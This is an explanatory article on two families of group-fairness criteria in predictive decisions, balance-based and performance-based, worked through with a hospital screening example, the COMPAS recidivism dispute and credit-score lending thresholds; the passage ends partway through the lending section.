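# Predicted Equally or Predicted Well: Two Kinds of Group Fairness in Predictive Decisions

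## Two kinds of fairness requirement: equal results and accurate results

Researchers who study group fairness in algorithmic decision making compare how a decision procedure treats different groups of people, such as men and women or patients of different races. Banks, universities and hospitals often base decisions on predictions about whether an applicant will repay a loan, a student will pass a course, or a patient has a disease. Researchers have proposed many definitions of what makes such predictions fair to groups, and most fall into two families.

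Balance-based fairness requires a chosen rate, such as the approval rate or an error rate, to be equal across groups. Performance-based fairness requires each group's predictions to be about as good as any available rule could make them, even if gaps between groups remain. A medical test that works badly for one ethnic group may fail both requirements. The remedies can still differ sharply, because a hospital can equalize two error rates either by lowering the higher one or by raising the lower one.

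### From a score to a decision

A predictor, or score, is a rule that gives each person an estimated probability of an outcome. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, give the example of a bank estimating whether someone will repay a mortgage. The bank cannot be certain, however much it knows about the applicant, just as nobody can know today whether it will rain on a given day next year.

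The bank or hospital turns the probability into a decision by setting a threshold and acting on everyone whose score is above it. A bank might lend to applicants with an estimated 80% chance of repaying, and a hospital might scan every patient whose estimated cancer risk exceeds 5%. The rule "flags" the people above the threshold. It can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a person who has the outcome but is not flagged, such as a sick patient sent home. A false positive is a person who is flagged but does not have the outcome. Lowering the threshold catches more of the people who have the outcome but also produces more false positives.

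Write Y = 1 for a person who has the outcome, D = 1 for a person whom the rule flags, and A for the person's group. Four rates then describe how things stand in group a:

- Base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome: P(Y = 1 | A = a)
- True positive rate, or sensitivity, the share of people with the outcome whom the rule flags: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a)
- False negative rate, the rest of those people: 1 − true positive rate
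- False positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the rule flags: P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a)

A group's overall error rate is the base rate times the false negative rate, plus the remaining share of the group times the false positive rate. Two groups can therefore have the same true and false positive rates but different overall error rates, because the outcome is more common in one of them.

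### Equal rates across groups

The simplest balance-based requirement is demographic parity, which means equal rates of favorable decisions: P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b). *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats two objections from earlier work. First, a bank can satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as the percentages match. This can happen without ill will if the bank has little data on the second group. Second, where base rates differ, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, one that approves exactly the people who will repay.

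Hardt and colleagues proposed two requirements that a perfect predictor always meets. Equal opportunity means equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in every group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

Equalized odds adds equal false positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

They defend these requirements partly by appealing to incentives. If a bank predicts repayment poorly in one group, equalized odds stops it from profiting fully from its better predictions in other groups, which gives it a reason to collect better data. The argument works best when the lost accuracy harms the decision maker, but in medicine much of the harm falls on patients.

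### Accurate predictions for each group

Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, distinguished the two kinds of requirement by what members of a group want from a prediction. In many applications, they wrote, the goal of a group is "not to be predicted equally but rather to be predicted well." For example, a student wants a place in an honors class only if she is qualified to succeed in it, since otherwise her academic record may suffer. A person who takes out a microloan and cannot repay it may end up much worse off. A drug is worth prescribing only to patients whose health it improves, since it may harm the others. In each case a mistaken "yes" can hurt the person who receives it, so a higher rate of yeses does not in itself benefit the group.

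The thesis *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) assigns utilities to a case like the drug prescription. An untreated patient has an expected utility of −0.4. Treatment raises this to 0 if the patient has no side effects and lowers it to −0.8 otherwise. The gain and the loss are the same size, so treatment makes sense only for patients whose chance of side effects is below 50%. If a smaller share of minority patients meets this condition, a hospital that wants equal treatment rates must treat some minority patients against their interest, withhold treatment from some majority patients whom it would help, or do some of both, which leaves both groups worse off.

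Blum and Lykouris considered balance useful for spotting inequities, especially where a person's interests conflict with accurate prediction. Their example was criminal justice, where a defendant wants to go free whether or not he is likely to reoffend. Where no such conflict exists, they thought enforcing balance could be absurd. If a health system has too little data on a minority to classify its members correctly, a balance requirement might lead it to deliberately give the majority worse treatment to make up for its failure with the minority, which Blum and Lykouris called "clearly inappropriate."

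Their own test for unfairness compares a group's predictions with those of a set of available rules, called benchmark rules. A rule f is unfair to a group g if some other rule in the set performs significantly better than f on g. The better rule is called a "witness" to the unfairness, and it may come from the decision maker, a third party or the group itself. The test does not use other groups' results. One way to read it is that a group without a witness would gain nothing by leaving to start, for example, its own lending agency.

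In *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) had already made a similar distinction, between parity and a requirement that each group collectively prefer the treatment it gets to the alternatives, regardless of disparities. Researchers are still studying the performance-based goal. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) examines how much data is needed to learn one predictor that performs nearly as well on every group as the best model for that group.

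### An example with 10,000 patients

Suppose a hospital screens 9,000 majority patients and 1,000 minority patients for a disease that 10% of each group has. The test detects 810 of the 900 sick majority patients (90%) and 70 of the 100 sick minority patients (70%). In both groups, it gives a false alarm for 10% of the healthy patients.

Equalized odds fails because the true positive rates are 90% for the majority and 70% for the minority. With this test alone, the hospital has no good way to raise the minority's rate. To reach 90%, it would have to flag two thirds of the minority patients who tested negative, chosen at random. That would find 20 more sick people but falsely flag 540 more healthy ones, and equalized odds would then require an equally high false alarm rate in the majority.

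Lowering the higher figure is easier. Hardt and colleagues showed how to reach equalized odds by adjusting a finished predictor, with some randomness and with different adjustments for different groups. Here the hospital can ignore the test for a randomly chosen quarter of majority patients and flag one in ten of those at random. For the majority as a whole this gives:

True positive rate = ¾ × 90% + ¼ × 10% = 70%

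False positive rate = ¾ × 10% + ¼ × 10% = 10%

Both rates now match the minority's, and equalized odds holds exactly. The middle column below shows the price.

| | Test as it stands | Equalized odds, by ignoring some results | A rule that finds 80% in the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick majority patients found (of 900) | 810 | 630 | 810 |
| Sick minority patients found (of 100) | 70 | 70 | 80 |
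| Sick patients missed in total | 120 | 300 | 110 |
| False alarms in total | 900 | 900 | 900 |

The hospital misses 180 more sick people, finds no additional sick people in the minority, and raises the same number of false alarms. Philosophers and fairness researchers call this leveling down, which means reaching equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) judged it ethically unjustifiable to use corrections that randomize predictions in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

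Under the performance-based test, the question is whether any available rule can find more than 70% of the sick minority patients without raising more false alarms. The limit on false alarms is needed because a rule that flags everyone finds all the sick. Suppose another diagnostic test finds 80% of the sick minority patients with the same 10% false-alarm rate. That test is a witness, so the hospital's present practice is unfair to the minority, and the remedy is to use the better test for minority patients. As the last column shows, ten more sick people then get a diagnosis and nobody loses one. A gap of ten percentage points remains between the groups, so the new arrangement still violates equalized odds.

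If no better rule exists, the current test passes despite the 20-point gap. A minority patient may find this standard of fairness inadequate, especially if there is no better rule because nobody gathered enough data on people like her.

The example also shows that someone has to decide what "better" means. In the minority, the test makes more mistakes (120 per 1,000 people) than a rule that declares everyone healthy (100). Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, make the same point about rare cancers, where a classifier that always answers "no cancer" can be more than 99% accurate. But if a missed case counts as much as ten false alarms, the test's errors are equivalent to 0.19 false alarms per patient in the majority and 0.39 in the minority, compared with 1.0 for declaring everyone healthy. Ignoring a quarter of the majority's results raises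 the majority's figure to 0.39 too.

### How equality comes about

Mittelstadt and colleagues trace leveling down to a general feature of equality requirements, which do not specify the level at which groups should be equal. A hospital that treats nobody satisfies demographic parity, and so does one that treats everybody. Developers usually choose, among the rules that are equal enough, the one that loses the least accuracy. The changes that lose the least accuracy are to decisions where the model's confidence is lowest, in both groups, so the worse-off group goes up and the better-off group comes down. The researchers saw this when they ran introductory examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. This pattern is milder than the hospital's case because the worse-off group gains, but the researchers argue that the better-off group's losses are often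 unnecessary for those gains.

The same risk has appeared in a deployed system, which Meta built to comply with a legal settlement. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced the disparities measured by the settlement's metrics, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities such as jobs. The system could satisfy the metrics even if the total number of ad views fell.

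Equality requirements can also change how people use a predictor. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents an economic model in which physicians care about both their patients and the payment they receive for using AI. In this model, requiring equal accuracy for two groups of patients distorts physicians' choice of when to use the AI. This can harm disadvantaged patients even when the groups differ only in how much it costs to improve the algorithm for them.

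Balance and accuracy do not always conflict. If a hospital had a test that found 90% of sick minority patients, at the same rate of false alarms, it would satisfy equalized odds and harm nobody. Chen and colleagues argued that developers should look for improvements of this kind before they constrain a model. They divided the gap in error between groups into three parts, which come from small or skewed samples, a type of model that suits one group better, and outcomes that the recorded information cannot predict. More data can shrink the first part, and new measurements can shrink the third. When they increased the training data for an income predictor from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between men and women in false negative rates fell by 40%. They estimated that a gap of about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind.

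*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) turns the idea into a condition that a fairness method does "no harm" if no group's average loss is higher than under the same kind of model with ordinary training. In tests on seven image datasets, many methods designed to remove bias did not reliably beat a carefully tuned ordinary model. A simpler technique, which trains the model on altered versions of the images, consistently narrowed the gaps between groups without reducing accuracy. For image classifiers, at least, leveling down may often be pointless because developers can improve the model instead.

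People's judgments of fairness seem to depend on where an accuracy gap comes from. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer predictors. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated a system with 88% accuracy for both races, one with 83% for both, and one that kept the difference. Participants preferred equal accuracy when they saw no difference between the separate models or had no information about them. When they saw a difference, they often rated the system that preserved it as fairer. The researchers recruited largely through a university engineering department and online data science groups, so the results may be weak evidence of what patients think.

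### Calibration and minimax fairness

Calibration means that scores match frequencies: among people given a score of 30%, about 30% have the outcome. Calibration within groups requires this in each group separately:

P(Y = 1 | score = s, A = a) = s

Calibration within groups belongs to the performance-based family because it compares each group's scores with that group's own outcomes. If a bank knew everyone's true probability of repaying, its scores would be calibrated in every group but would probably not give equal error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a weather forecast. A forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The forecast could not have been better, because nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny. Yet the sunny days in A were given an 80%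 chance of rain, and the sunny days in B only 20%. When base rates differ, calibration within groups and equalized odds are incompatible unless prediction is perfect.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* by comparing six ways in which groups can differ. The best possible predictor with access to group membership was calibrated within groups in all six cases, but was not guaranteed to have equal error rates in any of them. A gap in error rates alone is therefore weak evidence that someone has built a bad model for one of the groups.

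However, calibration is a weak guarantee. A bank could score every member of a group at the group's average repayment rate. These scores would be perfectly calibrated, but if the average fell below the threshold, the bank would deny loans even to the members most likely to repay. The witness test can detect this if some available rule distinguishes between the group's members.

Minimax fairness makes the error of the worst-predicted group as small as possible. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, write it as a choice of rule h from a set H, where ε_k(h) is the average loss in group k:

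choose h in H to minimize max_k ε_k(h)

No group has a higher error under the minimax rule than under a rule that gives every group the same error. The minimax rule is chosen from candidates that include any such equal-error rule, so its largest error cannot exceed that shared error. If a minimax rule has unequal errors, a developer can therefore equalize them only by raising the error of at least one group.

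The minimax criterion does not favor either arrangement in the hospital example. With missed cases weighted ten to one, the worst-off group's weighted error is 0.39 both before and after the hospital starts ignoring results. Diana and colleagues also propose a version that sets a ceiling on every group's error and then minimizes the overall error. This version would keep the original test. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) proposes minimizing the highest group error, then the second highest, and so on.

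Minimax fairness is weaker than the test of Blum and Lykouris in one respect. It puts the worst-predicted group first, so it may leave a group in the middle with a worse rule than the best one available. It can also raise the error of well-predicted groups to help the worst-predicted group, whereas leveling down raises their error without helping anyone.

### What counts as an available rule

The simplest way to give each group its best rule is to train a separate rule for each group. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017) shows that this can improve accuracy for both the majority and the minority. But in preliminary trials, Chen and colleagues found that separate models made more errors in both groups, because each model learned from fewer people. When a person belongs to several groups, one rule has to serve all of those groups.

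*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) turns the search for better rules into a public contest, modeled on the rewards that software companies pay for reports of bugs. A participant submits a group together with a model that predicts the group better, so a group that is merely hard to predict does not qualify. The organizers check the claim on data that participants have not seen, then add the improvement to the existing model. *Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 46 teams of students predicted incomes from census data. Eleven teams produced twenty accepted improvements, and the combined model beat the best single team's model by only about 0.01% in squared error. The trial shows that the procedure can run, but it provides much less evidence about how many unfair predictions the procedure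 would find in a bank or a hospital.

A contest of this kind cannot reveal a better rule if that rule needs different data. If a hospital never recorded the symptoms that identify the disease in minority patients, no submission will improve the predictions for those patients. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that when a group's error stays high after many people have tried to reduce it, this is a sign that someone should collect new data.

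Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, add that a decision maker who wants to discriminate could rig the comparison by deleting the information that identifies a group, or by admitting only bad rules for that group into the benchmark set. They conclude that outsiders should scrutinize the choice of groups and benchmark rules separately from the guarantee.

Accuracy may not be the right aim, even with a well-chosen benchmark. Pfohl and colleagues consider it justified when patients at higher estimated risk benefit more from treatment and there is enough treatment for everyone who should have it. When treatment is scarce, or when the people at highest risk don't benefit most, a hospital can predict risk as accurately as possible for every group and still distribute care badly.

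## Criminal risk scores: accurate in each group, unequal in their errors

Courts in the United States use risk scores to help decide whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home. One of the most widely used is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which the company Northpointe developed. It combines a defendant's criminal history with answers to a questionnaire about employment, housing, drug use and similar matters, and produces a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. The questionnaire does not ask about race. In 2016 a dispute began over whether COMPAS treated racial groups fairly. Critics pointed out that its errors differed between groups, while defenders pointed out that a given score meant about the same risk in each group, and both sides' figures were correct.

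### The dispute over COMPAS

The criticism came from the news organization ProPublica. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of people screened in 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, where the score mainly informs pretrial release decisions. They searched public records for new arrests within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They counted a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

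| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: arrested again within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate: scored 5 or more, among those not arrested again | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate: scored 4 or less, among those arrested again | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Precision: arrested again, among those who scored 5 or more | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

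ProPublica emphasized the two middle rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high score, and white defendants who reoffended were much more likely than Black ones to have a low score.

Northpointe answered by citing precision, shown in the last row. Precision is the share of flagged people who went on to reoffend, and it was about the same for both races. Other researchers defended COMPAS by checking each score separately. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) reported that among defendants who scored 7, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended. A judge who saw a 7 could therefore draw the same conclusion whatever the defendant's race, which is the main point of calibration within groups.

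The gap does not depend on ProPublica's cutoff or its data, both of which critics also questioned. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 or more as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high score. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how the reporters assembled their two-year dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts precision, which depends on how common reoffending is. It has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

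### Why both sides were right

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explained the dispute with an equation that links the four rows of the table. In the equation, p is a group's base rate, PPV is precision (also called positive predictive value), and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the rule correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of them. Precision then determines how many people the rule flags by mistake. At a precision of 60%, two mistaken flags accompany every three correct ones, and in general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken flags for each correct one. Dividing the number of mistaken flags by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

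FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. Suppose precision is 0.6 and the false negative rate is 0.4 in both groups:

- With a base rate of 50%, 500 of 1,000 people reoffend and the rule flags 300 of them. It also flags 200 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%.
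- With a base rate of 30%, 300 of 1,000 people reoffend and the rule flags 180 of them. It also flags 120 of the 700 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 17%.

A court that wants to close this gap has to give up something else. If it sets the false positive rate at 17% in both groups and keeps precision at 60%, the rule will miss 74% of reoffenders in the first group and 40% in the second. If it instead accepts the first group's error rates in both groups, precision in the second group falls to 39%, so most of the people flagged there would not have reoffended.

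The same equation reproduces ProPublica's figures. The higher base rate among Black defendants raises their false positive rate by a factor of about 1.6 relative to that of white defendants. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than white ones, which raises the rate by a further factor of 1.4, while slightly better precision for Black defendants lowers it by about 15%. Together these make the false positive rate 1.9 times as high, with the base rate contributing the most.

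### The conflict for scores without a cutoff

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict exists even before anyone chooses a cutoff. They considered three conditions on a score:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

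Their theorem states that a score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates.

The proof is short. If a score is calibrated in a group, the group's average score equals its base rate b. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. The second and third conditions make x and y the same in both groups. In each group, then,

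(1 − b)x + by = b, or equivalently (1 − b)x = b(1 − y)

One solution is perfect prediction, x = 0 and y = 1, where everyone without the outcome scores 0 and everyone with it scores 1. For any other x and y, only one value of b solves the equation, so the two groups must have the same base rate.

Even approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem also applies to judges who estimate risk without software, since it makes no assumption about where the estimates come from.

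Later researchers have looked for weaker fairness requirements that can be met at the same time. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) defines a condition that every calibrated score meets and that, unlike calibration, is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) proposes minimizing a weighted sum of errors while keeping the gap in false negative rates within a tolerance, such as five percentage points. A tolerance is easier to meet than exact equality, but someone has to choose it and the weights.

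*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves a broader result, that passing a finite checklist of fairness criteria never guarantees that a predictor is fair. Each criterion compares the average of some quantity in two groups, such as the share of people with a high score. The proof represents the whole difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion measures the arrow along one direction, and the result is zero if the arrow is at right angles to that direction. A finite checklist covers only finitely many directions, so a nonzero arrow can be at right angles to all of them. A criterion that measures along the arrow itself would then show a difference that the checklist missed. This holds even when base rates are equal, as long as the groups' data differ in some way.

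The theorem counts every difference between the groups' data as possible unfairness, including differences that have no bearing on the decision. The differences left over may also be tiny. In the researchers' tests on COMPAS data, the remaining difference became too small to measure after the two most informative criteria. A more practical result in the same paper gives a minimum for how unequal a useful rule must be. The gap between groups in the share of people flagged, plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, must be at least

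(difference in base rates) × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In ProPublica's data this minimum is about 3.5 percentage points, while the actual gaps add up to about 45. So unequal base rates make only a small part of the disparity unavoidable. A court could remove much of the rest by using a different cutoff for each race, with some randomization, but a flag would then mean something different for Black and white defendants.

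### Unequal errors without a wrong forecast

Error rates can differ between groups even when the predictions are accurate for both. In an example from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, a ten-day forecast gives city A an 80% chance of rain each day and city B a 20% chance, and it rains on eight days in city A and two in city B. Suppose a radio station issues a warning whenever the chance of rain is above 50%. City A gets a warning every day, including its two sunny days, so its false positive rate is 100% and its false negative rate is zero. City B never gets a warning, so its false positive rate is zero and its false negative rate is 100%.

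In the original example, the mayor of city A complains that its sunny days were just as sunny as those in B, and that the gloomy forecasts hurt tourism. Nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny, so a forecaster could satisfy her only by understating the chance of rain in A or overstating it in B.

Defendants who score 8 and never reoffend are like the sunny days in A. They did nothing to justify the high score, but they looked the same to the court as others who went on to reoffend. The comparison assumes that the score already uses all the relevant information. If better information could separate the two kinds of defendant, the mayor's complaint would be stronger.

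Calibration cannot show whether someone left that information out, as with the bank that scores everyone in a group at the group's average. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a decision maker who uses the same trick to favor a group. This person wants to release every white defendant and detains anyone whose estimated risk is above 30%. In both races, 20% of defendants reoffend. The decision maker uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. All these scores are calibrated, but the decision maker detains the Black defendants who score 40% and no white defendants. The witness test of Blum and Lykouris could expose the scheme if a benchmark rule uses prior arrests for white defendants too.

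Corbett-Davies and colleagues had no evidence that any developer had done this deliberately. They found that a standard statistical model, trained on the Broward data without race, predicted violent reoffending slightly better than COMPAS. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, their model rated the reoffender as higher risk 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS. Adding race did not improve the model.

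### What equal rates would cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used their model to estimate what a court would lose by equalizing rates. They studied 3,377 Black and white defendants, tracking arrests for violent crime within two years. Each rule had to detain 30% of defendants, about the share with a violence score of 5 or more. They assumed that every detention burdens society equally and that every violent crime does equal harm. Under those assumptions, the best rule is to detain everyone whose risk is above a single cutoff, regardless of race.

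That rule detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not later commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

Removing a disparity requires different cutoffs for different races, so the court releases some people above the single cutoff and detains an equal number below it. In the table, "low risk" detainees are those whom the single-cutoff rule would have released.

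| What the rule equalizes | Detainees who are low risk | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |
| False positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rates overall (demographic parity) | 17% | 9% |

Equalizing false positive rates would mean jailing about 42 lower-risk people in place of 42 higher-risk people for every 1,000 defendants. Violent crime would rise by 7%, which means 107 violent crimes for every 100 that would otherwise have occurred.

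These estimates show that equality reduces safety, but they do not show that the reduction is too large to accept. The calculation leaves out the disparity itself and any long-term effects of jailing more people from one community. It also treats detaining a parent who is their children's only caregiver as no more harmful than any other detention. It relies on arrests, which are an imperfect record of crime, although the researchers considered arrests for violent offenses less prone to racial bias than arrests for minor ones.

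Race-specific cutoffs also face a legal obstacle. A court using them might release a Black defendant and detain an equally risky white one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expected such a policy to trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard American courts apply to racial classifications.

### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

A court usually cannot satisfy all of these criteria at once, so philosophers have asked which ones fairness requires. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, points out that people who speak of a "fairness tradeoff" assume that calibration and equal false positive rates both capture something important. Long argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

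Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further with an example about coins. Each person is randomly given a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly assigned to room A or room B. A predictor uses the labeled chance as each person's score and predicts heads whenever it is above 50%. No other predictor can be expected to do as well, and this one ignores which room a person is in. Hedden concludes that it treats nobody unfairly because of their room.

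Suppose the random draw gives the following result, with the coins landing heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, by chance of heads | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Base rate | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Precision | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Overall error rate | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

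The predictor satisfies calibration within groups but violates the other ten statistical criteria that Hedden considers, including equal precision, equal error rates and demographic parity. Its performance differs between the rooms because more of the coins in room B have close to a 50% chance of heads, which makes them harder to predict. The rooms have equal base rates, which is one of the exceptions in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. But that exception guarantees only that some score meets all three of the theorem's conditions, such as a score of 50% for everyone, and a more informative score may still fail to meet them.

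The argument shows that a fair predictor can have unequal error rates, but it does not rule out unfairness behind the gaps in COMPAS. As Hedden acknowledges, room membership is random and has no history of oppression, whereas race affects both how people behave and what their records contain. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarizes a direct reply that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. One difference is that the label on a coin gives the chance for that coin, while a risk score infers one defendant's chance from the records of other people.

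Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their race or other morally arbitrary traits. Under this principle, whether unequal false positive rates are unfair depends on what justifies detention. If detention is justified by the fact that a person would reoffend, people who would not reoffend should face the same risk of detention in every group, so unequal false positive rates are unfair. If it is justified by the risk that a court can reasonably estimate, a single cutoff satisfies the principle.

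Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that error rates matter morally because fairness is usually about how people act. Hellman considers equal accuracy of scores poorly suited to measuring fair treatment because it concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant rather than what the judge should do. Error rates bear more directly on action, because a decision maker has to weigh the harm of detaining someone needlessly against the harm of releasing someone who reoffends.

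Hellman's preferred measure is the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In ProPublica's data, the ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. At a cutoff of 5, COMPAS's errors therefore tended to be too harsh for Black defendants and too lenient for white defendants. Hellman regards such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfair in itself. The data may reflect bias, or the score may compound an earlier injustice, for example by counting unstable housing against people who have it because of past discrimination.

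Hedden's coins give a ratio of 3 in room A and 1 in room B, so the measure can suggest unfairness where there is none. Hedden still accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, and suggests that the remedy may be to change how a court acts on the predictions or the conditions that produced the difference. Hellman's view and Hedden's both support investigating a gap like the one in Broward County before deciding whether to remove it.

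Hellman's main remedy is better prediction, which reduces both kinds of error. A developer might let the model use race to determine which other information counts. If unstable housing predicted reoffending among white defendants but not among Black defendants, the model could ignore it for Black defendants. Many developers assume that American law forbids this, but Hellman argues that it is less restrictive. In the Broward data, though, adding race did not improve prediction, so the gains would depend on what information a court has.

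### What a defendant wants from a prediction

Blum and Lykouris accept that balance has a role in criminal justice because a defendant wants to be released, not to be forecast accurately. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* makes the same point about offenders, for whom a false positive is bad and a false negative is good.

This undermines the argument for judging a predictor only by how well it predicts each group. In ProPublica's data, 461 white defendants had low scores and then reoffended. A more accurate rule for white defendants would flag more of them, and under Blum and Lykouris's test, the existence of such a rule would show that COMPAS is unfair to white defendants. But the newly flagged defendants would gain nothing and might lose their freedom. The people who would gain are potential victims, many of whom may belong to the same racial group. A group's interest in accurate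 prediction is therefore much less clear here than in medicine.

The size of the harm depends on what a court does with the score. Chouldechova analyzed a simple policy in which people with high scores receive a harsher penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups equals the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the extra penalty. With ProPublica's error rates, if a high score added 100 days in jail, Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend an average of 21 more days there than white defendants who would not reoffend. Some agencies instead use a risk score to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending. A high score may then be a benefit, and the people with the most reason to complain are those who needed help but scored too low to get it.

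Even where balance is a reasonable concern, enforcing it can harm one group without helping the other. Broward County could equalize false positive rates by giving high scores to about 318 more white defendants who would not reoffend, which would help nobody. It could instead give low scores to about 384 more Black defendants who would not reoffend, sparing them unnecessary detention. But a court cannot identify these people in advance, so a higher cutoff for Black defendants would also release some who go on to reoffend.

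Blum and Lykouris add that the remedies for such inequities are often changes to policy rather than to the algorithm. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest several such changes that keep a single cutoff. A court could collect better data to reduce errors, or raise the cutoff for everyone so that it wrongly detains fewer people of every race. It could also replace jail with community supervision, so that a false positive harms a defendant much less.

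## Lending: credit scores and who gains from an extra loan

A defendant gains from a low risk score whether or not the score is accurate. A loan applicant's interests are more mixed, because a loan can pay for a home or a business, but a borrower who defaults damages their credit record and may find it harder to borrow again. Equal approval rates can therefore cost the lender money and harm some of the people who receive the extra loans.

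### One score and five lending rules

Hardt and colleagues tested their definitions on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003. The scores run from 300 to 850, and a higher score means a lower risk. The researchers compared Asian, Black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white people. They counted a person as defaulting if he or she fell at least 90 days behind on any account during the next 18 to 24 months. The predicted outcome is avoiding default, so the true positive rate is the share of non-defaulters who qualify for a loan, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters who qualify.

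Lenders commonly require a score of 620 for a loan at their standard "prime" rates. At that score, 82% of people did not default. The researchers took this as the point where a lender breaks even, which implies how much a bad loan costs relative to a good one:

0.82 × gain from a good loan = 0.18 × loss from a bad loan

One default therefore cancels the profit from about 4.6 repaid loans. The researchers used that ratio to calculate what share of the maximum profit a lender would keep under each rule.

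| Rule | How the lender sets the threshold | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each group, the score at which 82% of that group avoid default | 100% |
| One common threshold | 620 for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | A threshold for each group that makes true positive rates equal | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two thresholds for each group, with a lottery between them | 80.2% |
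| Demographic parity | A threshold for each group that makes approval rates equal | 69.8% |

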